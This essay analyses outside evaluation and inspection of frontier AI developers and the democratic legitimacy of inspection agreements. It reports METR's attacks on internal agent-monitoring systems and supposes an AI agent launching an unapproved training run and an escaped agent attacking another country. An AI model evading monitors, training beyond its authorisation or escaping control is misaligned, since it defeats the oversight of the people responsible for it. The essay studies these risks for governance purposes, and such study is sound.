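METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing internal agents, and reported several new vulnerabilities in March. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses. A company could report nearly complete monitoring and still have gaps like these.

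Compute allocation should be the easiest to check, because the job scheduler records chip-hours, but classifying those hours is difficult. If a developer uses 600,000 chip-hours on capabilities, 100,000 on safety, and 300,000 on research that serves both, the safety share is 10% or 40%, depending on whether it counts the mixed work as safety. An outsider would need total chip-hours from a source that covers every cluster, the developer's rule for mixed projects, and a random sample of jobs to classify independently.

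METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. The cancellation is not evidence that Anthropic's account of its compute is false. But pacing proposals such as Dean and Larsen's depend on outsiders being able to check this division, and an agreement that relied on such a check would have to prevent the developer from cancelling it.

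### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), which covers both sides, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

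The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public can't settle the dispute without knowing what information was involved and which rules covered it. Both accounts could be partly right. An employee might break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator something it needed, and a company might enforce such a rule more strictly when the information was unwelcome. Other employees could become more cautious whichever account is correct.

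That caution could make an inspector much less likely to hear about a problem. Suppose three of a company's 100 researchers know about the agent's unapproved training run, and the inspector interviews 15 researchers at random. She has about a 39% chance of meeting at least one who knows. If each of the three has only a 50% chance of mentioning it when interviewed, her chance of hearing about the run falls to about 21%.

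Staff would need a private channel to a rival state's inspectors, and the same kind of channel would help here. Staff could use it to raise anything relevant to the agreed claims without asking a manager first, while unrelated trade secrets stayed protected. If the company wanted to discipline someone over contact with an inspector, an independent person could first read the messages and decide whether the agreement covered them. This would also protect the company, because an employee who leaked unrelated secrets couldn't claim that the inspection covered the leak.

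### How the terms differed

METR's rights varied a good deal between engagements, sometimes at the same company within a few weeks. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under terms that let Anthropic edit the summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let the company veto publication. An earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

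| Engagement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research speed, August–October | How much AI accelerates research | Internal data, about 15 interviews, scores of unreleased models | METR controlled the conclusions; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Attack on Hugging Face, August | Agents' behaviour, mostly in one week | About 1,300 transcripts, conversations with staff, six days on site | Open to redaction, with no important redactions beyond those noted |
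| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ability to do AI research | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days with the model | Anthropic could edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | One section of a risk report | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Four developers, February–March | Risk from agents used inside the companies | Internal models with their reasoning, non-public evidence | Companies approved the release of non-public evidence but had no editorial control |

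In each case the developer agreed to work with METR, and METR had no power to order changes. By contrast, a company would not choose its state inspector. The inspector might also lack the power to order changes, but her government could act on her report.

Anthropic has since offered more access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The announcement came only two weeks before the assessment of Anthropic's research speed ended, so the assessment is at best a partial test of embedded evaluation. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

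METR largely meets the financial condition. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic or OpenAI for the two main investigations, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But it still depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect that access in future. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had also discussed a job with the company, then received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

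Companies have their own reasons to be cautious about sharing secrets with evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But every evaluator that holds a developer's secrets is another place where thieves could steal them, which is a further reason to keep the most sensitive records in a clean room.

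METR cannot order changes, so it has relied on publishing criticism. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate to show this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR expected the company to revise the public report in response.

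Publicity is less useful when readers can't see whether a company has fixed the problem. After the October exercise on its monitoring system, OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. METR could check only if OpenAI let it back in. An inspection agreement could give the evaluator a right to return and repeat the test.

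## Which agreements need democratic legitimacy

Whether an inspection agreement needs democratic legitimacy depends largely on the powers it grants. Few people would argue that voters had to approve METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI, since METR could only publish criticism. A US-China inspectorate that could halt a training run would have far more power over people who never chose it.

### Four powers an agreement can confer

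An agreement can give someone the power to gather facts, judge compliance, set limits or coerce. In the training-run case, an inspector gathers facts when she copies the scheduler entries and permissions for March. She judges compliance when she concludes that one run had no approval. Whoever chose the threshold of 1,000 chip-hours set a limit, and a government coerces the developer if it orders the developer to delete the resulting model.

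An agreement should need more public authorisation the more its powers interfere with people's interests. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argues that legitimacy gives people a reason to obey decisions that go against their own interests, even when they could easily evade them. A policy that significantly affects life, liberty or property therefore needs a stronger justification than one that leaves everybody better off. A developer loses little when an outsider reads its scheduler, but a deletion order could destroy months of work.

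Even so, gathering facts needs some justification. *Legitimacy as the right to function* (Hilbrich, 2021) points out that many global institutions neither coerce anyone nor create moral obligations, and proposes asking whether they have a right to function. An evaluator could lack that right if it read engineers' private messages without telling them, since a company's consent to share its own secrets doesn't obviously cover its employees' secrets.

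Judging compliance calls for competence and independence more than a popular vote, because voters have no special ability to tell whether a training run matches its permission. But a finding of breach can have large consequences. If it allows China to resume its own training the next day, the developer should have a chance to answer the evidence first.

The need for public authorisation rises most sharply when someone sets a limit, because the limit decides how much risk other people must accept. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that superior knowledge gives someone a right to rule (recounted in Rost, 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). Knowing what an agent can do with 1,000 chip-hours doesn't entitle an engineer to set the limit.

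Coercion always needs a legal basis, but enforcing a limit can involve less political choice than setting one. A court that fines a developer under a clear statute applies a choice the legislature has already made. An official who may stop any model she considers dangerous both sets the limit and enforces it, so she needs more authorisation than the court.

This division helps to test the two views of authority. Suppose two agreements detect 90% of forbidden runs and carry the same penalties, but six companies chose the 1,000 chip-hour threshold for one in private, while a legislature chose it for the other after public hearings. Both restrain developers equally well until researchers show that an agent can produce a dangerous model with 400 chip-hours. Legislators who ignore the finding may lose their seats, while the companies can keep the old threshold and their inspectors will enforce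 it as well as before. The democratic view explains this flaw in the private agreement. But a vote wouldn't help settle whether an agent started a run on 14 March. For that, the public needs an inspector whom the developer can't pressure.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) provides the most useful standard for a body that sets limits across borders. It covers bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council, which make rules and impose consequences for breaking them but are not governments. An inspectorate that limited training runs and triggered penalties would have similar powers, though a two-country agreement is smaller than most of the institutions the paper covers.

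They reject three simpler standards. The consent of states isn't enough, because many governments rule without their people's authority and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states counts for more, but a weak democracy may have little real choice about joining a body like the WTO, and voters never influence many of the decisions officials make there. Global democracy would address these problems, but there is no worldwide political community to practise it.

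Their own standard has five parts. The table adds an example of how an AI inspectorate might fail each one.

| Requirement | What it means | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | The body does not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security | Inspectors pass on the names of engineers who spoke to them, and a government jails the engineers |
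| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative would do significantly more good without excessive costs of switching | Inspectors still read staff messages after sealed equipment can give better assurance |
| Institutional integrity | The body's conduct broadly matches its own procedures and goals | It promises equal treatment but excuses developers from powerful countries |
| Consent of democratic states | Democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to agree | Congress votes to leave, but the inspectors claim a right to stay |
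| Openness to outside challenge | Outsiders get the information and reasons they need to dispute the rules | Officials will not explain why the threshold is 1,000 chip-hours |

The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme shows how an institution can lose its integrity. The programme let Iraq, which was under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food, but more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane think the most damning charge is that UN officials hadn't followed their own accountability procedures. AI inspectors would face similar temptations if their verdict could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

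Buchanan and Keohane argue that a body's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of three considerations it satisfies, and the more fully it satisfies them: acceptability, benefit and integrity. A body that fell short on one or two could still be legitimate if the alternatives were grim enough and it had the means and the will to improve. This exception could excuse too much in AI, where supporters of almost any agreement can describe the alternative as a catastrophe, so the condition about improvement matters most here. An inspectorate that had known for two years that its staff favoured one company, and had done nothing, could not rely on the exception.

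There is a strong presumption that legitimacy requires democratic consent, but the requirement isn't absolute. Buchanan and Keohane say that a body created to prevent unjust wars wouldn't lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one opposed it. Similarly, if an elected government were secretly training a forbidden model, its objections would hardly discredit the inspectors.

The requirement of outside challenge is most relevant to whether limiting power is enough. Keohane's earlier work with Grant defined accountability by standards, information and sanctions. His work with Buchanan adds that people must be able to dispute the standards themselves and the choice of who applies them. A developer could be fully accountable to an inspectorate and still fail this test if nobody outside could question the threshold.

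Outsiders often cannot tell whether a secretive body works, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest judging it partly by its openness. They compare it to a used car whose seller won't let a mechanic examine it, which gives the buyer reason to suspect a fault even without finding one. Inspection agreements are harder to judge this way, because some secrecy protects the public, and METR's redactions at Anthropic were partly meant to avoid helping competitors. But the presumption in favour of openness allows exceptions. An inspectorate could withhold a training method and still publish its reasons for the threshold and the number of times developers refused it access.

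Buchanan and Keohane also expect scattered information to restrain officials. An inspectorate can't know what a satellite analyst, a chip trader and a former engineer might work out together, so it has reason to avoid conduct they could expose. This restraint works only if such people exist and can afford to do the work. Cohen and Suzor warn that public-interest groups often lack the money and technical expertise to take part in technology governance.

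### Legitimacy from participation and from results

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) takes two sources of legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Decisions have input legitimacy if they come from the preferences of the people they govern. They have output legitimacy if they solve common problems and protect people from abuse. A citizens' vote on the chip-hour threshold would add to input legitimacy, while an inspector who found a dangerous run in time would add to output legitimacy.

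The view that limiting power is enough relies mainly on output legitimacy. Scharpf places *The Federalist* in that tradition, along with independent courts and central banks. But good results also require a body that can act, and each additional veto makes action harder. Suppose both governments, a court and a panel of experts had to agree before anyone could halt a run, and each would independently agree to halt a dangerous one 80% of the time. All four would agree only 41% of the time, so the vetoes that restrain the inspectorate would also let developers continue most dangerous runs.

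Scharpf also argues that, at least within a democratic state, success on one side cannot fully make up for failure on the other. A central bank sets policy without facing an election, but the legislature normally states the bank's purpose and can end its independence. Rost makes the related point that delegation to unelected experts works because those who delegate can monitor the experts and revoke their powers.

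The European Union is an example of delegated authority that is difficult to revoke. Governments gave the European Court of Justice authority to interpret their treaties, and they can reverse its interpretations only by amending the treaties unanimously, with ratification in every member state. According to Scharpf, the court's interpretations went far beyond what the governments had intended. An AI inspectorate could also go beyond what the parties to its agreement intended. If it decided that ten linked jobs counted as one training run, it would in effect lower the threshold while claiming only to judge compliance. If changing the agreement required every party's approval, that decision would stand as long as one party supported it.

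### The same questions for four agreements

The table compares a developer's voluntary evaluator, the September accord, a limit agreed between companies, and reciprocal US-China inspection. The last two are proposals, so their columns describe the form they would probably take.

| | Voluntary evaluator | Accord with the president | Limit agreed between companies | Reciprocal US-China inspection |
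|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the rule? | The developer and the evaluator, by contract | The president and six executives | The developers | The two governments |
| Whom does it bind? | The developer, while it consents | Six companies, but only morally | The companies that agree and, in effect, their customers | Frontier developers in both countries |
| Who bears the cost? | The developer, and staff whose work the evaluator reads | The companies pay for audits; the public bears the remaining risk | Customers wait longer; everyone bears the risk the limit allows | Developers reveal secrets; other countries bear the remaining risk |
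| Who sees the findings? | The developer in full, the public after redactions | A committee of each company's board | The companies and any mutual auditor | Both governments |
| Who can replace the inspector? | The developer | Presumably the company | The companies | The government that sent her |
| Main powers | Gather facts, give an opinion | Gather facts, judge controls | Set limits, judge compliance | All four, if the governments enforce the findings |
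| Need for public authorisation | Low | Low for the audits, high if the companies' standards become national limits | High once companies cannot freely leave | High |

The evaluator needs little public authorisation because it cannot give anyone orders, but it must be independent of the developer for outsiders to believe it. It could acquire a public mandate later. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, give the example of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors humanitarian law under a mandate in the Geneva Conventions. They think states could delegate similar authority over AI to bodies with a moral mission, and possibly to bodies of experts.

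The accord has a better claim to a democratic mandate than a private contract does, because voters elected the president who signed it. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him as calling it "almost like a constitution, in a way". A constitution usually settles who may make rules and how the public can remove those rule-makers. The accord lets companies write their own standards and gives the public no way to remove an auditor. Rugaber and colleagues report that the Speaker of the House joined the president's meeting with the executives, but his attendance does not replace a vote in Congress. The weak mandate matters little while the auditors only check companies' own controls, but it would matter much more if officials treated a company's internal standard as proof that its model was safe enough for everyone.

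A company is free to limit its own training. If one of five frontier developers stops at a limit, its customers can turn to the other four. But if all five agree to stop and penalise any company that leaves the agreement, customers have no other supplier, and the limit works much like a law. Erman and Furendal accept that technology companies can promote values such as transparency, but point out that nobody has authorised them to decide on behalf of others. A limit set by companies could still be good, since they may know more about the danger than legislators do.

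In the US-China case, American voters couldn't dismiss the Chinese inspectors, so the voters' control would have to come from the terms their representatives approved, including a right to withdraw. Rost describes Han's classification of AI governance, in which the most pressing problems arise where authority is binding but the process is not democratic. A reciprocal agreement that two leaders signed without asking their legislatures would fall into that category.

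### An agreement with an autocracy

An agreement with China might prevent a disaster even if the Chinese public had no say in the agreement. On Buchanan and Keohane's account, the Chinese government couldn't give the agreement democratic legitimacy by signing it, because that government has no democratic authority to pass on. Americans could still authorise their own side of the agreement. For Chinese citizens, the agreement's legitimacy would have to rest mainly on whether it made them safer and respected their basic rights.

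Inspection could strengthen the Chinese state against its own people. An AI agent that searches staff messages for evidence of forbidden training runs could also search them for political dissent. A defensible agreement would let inspectors report on chips, models and training runs but forbid them to pass on employees' private views.

An inspectorate could discredit itself by letting a suspected cheater judge its own case. Buchanan and Keohane mention the UN Commission on Human Rights, which lost credibility because its members included notorious abusers. Libya chaired it in 2003. In a two-country agreement, each government will probably sit on the body that hears complaints against it. Adding experts from other countries could help, though the US and Chinese governments would have to agree on whom to trust.

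Even with these problems, an agreement that restrains both countries could pass the comparative-benefit test more easily than a purely democratic one that leaves China out.

### An elected government that plays favourites

An elected government can misuse inspection too. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how this might happen under a secret framework. Officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" before an election and deny it to the Democrats. The president could also hold back one company's model while releasing one from a competitor his family had invested in. These examples are hypothetical and come from a think tank that opposes much of what the administration does, but it accepts that the June export-control action against Anthropic may have been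 legitimate.

An elected president has authority to govern, but a biased inspection under that president is still unfair. A majority might even approve of officials punishing an unpopular company. The view based on limiting power handles this case better because it would prevent any one group of officials from choosing the evidence, judging it and imposing the penalty. Buchanan and Keohane similarly think many independent groups should do the monitoring, while legislatures are better placed to impose sanctions.

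The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Courts would need to act quickly, because the June withdrawal lasted less than three weeks and a ruling might take longer than that. A judge could hold a short hearing within days and a full one later. The government would also have to publish how it treated models with similar test results, to expose any favouritism.

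### Countries with no seat

Other countries would live with the risks that Washington and Beijing accepted. Scharpf gives an older example from economics, in which German interest rates could raise unemployment in France although French voters had no say over the German central bank. For international agreements, he argues that reasonable voters can ask only that the result be better for them than having no agreement. Invented numbers show how little that test may require:

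| | United States | China | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Loose limit | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Strict limit | 3 | 3 | 2 |

All three countries would be better off with either limit than with no agreement. The United States and China would choose the loose limit, although it leaves Brazil exposed and produces a lower total, 7 instead of 8. Their agreement could therefore pass Scharpf's test in every country and still be unfair to Brazil.

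Giving every country an equal vote might also be unfair, because the countries with most of the chips would bear most of the burden. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses an alternative to global democracy that lets each state decide whether to join an agreement, and sees this freedom as an advantage when some states have more at stake than others. But while this freedom protects countries from rules they don't want, it doesn't protect them from risks that other countries create. For example, an escaped AI agent could target Brazil whether or not Brazil had signed an inspection agreement.

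The countries differ less in their exposure to danger. A Brazilian hospital could suffer as much from a cyberattack as an American one, even though Brazil trains no frontier models. This supports giving outside countries more say over how much risk is acceptable than over how inspectors enter a laboratory in California. Even without a vote, these countries could receive the main findings and submit objections that the inspectorate had to answer publicly. This influence would be weak, but it would meet part of Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of outside challenge.

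### Consent for facts, law for limits

These cases suggest that fact-finding may begin with the developer's consent, as long as employees are protected, but that binding limits need a law, published reasons, independent review and an expiry date. The law makes someone answerable for the limit, and the published reasons give critics something to dispute. Independent review protects companies from partisan officials, and the expiry date stops a limit from lasting merely because nobody can agree to change it.

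In the training-run case, an evaluator could start reading permissions under a contract next month. Its reports might help a legislature choose between a limit of 400 chip-hours and one of 1,000. The legislature would publish its reasons, a developer could appeal against a finding of breach, and the limit would expire after two years unless legislators renewed it. An agreement with China would also need a basis in American law, although a law passed in Beijing would not give Chinese voters the same control as American voters.

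The expiry date could start a race. If a limit ended on 31 December, each developer would have reason to spend the autumn preparing a large run for 1 January. Inspectors should therefore stay after the limit ends, perhaps for another six months, so that each side can see whether the other is racing. Legislators could also vote on renewal well before the deadline. Neither measure would help if one party wanted the agreement to fail.

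The strongest objection from those who would settle for limiting power is that a law may come too late. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year without a binding limit and 1% with one. Waiting two years for legislation would add about two percentage points to the risk. Companies could adopt voluntary limits in the meantime, but a developer that expects others to cheat may not keep to one. A legislature can reduce the delay by creating a temporary emergency power in advance. If it has not, Buchanan and Keohane's exception for grim alternatives offers some support for a short binding limit without full authorisation, provided that its makers publish the evidence and submit it to the legislature immediately. This argument weakens each time the limit is extended.

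Supporters of a democratic mandate can object that consent-based fact-finding settles political questions before the public gets a say. Erman and Furendal warn that judging AI governance only by its outcomes treats the agenda as already set and overlooks who influenced it. The developer that gives evaluators access may also have chosen what they measure. If they spend two years measuring threats from hacking and none measuring lost jobs, legislators will find it much easier to write a limit on hacking than one on job losses.

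This is a good reason to fund evaluators whom developers don't choose, and to let legislators and the public propose what those evaluators study. It is a weaker reason to delay the first inspections, because without inspections a legislature would depend even more on what the companies choose to tell it.
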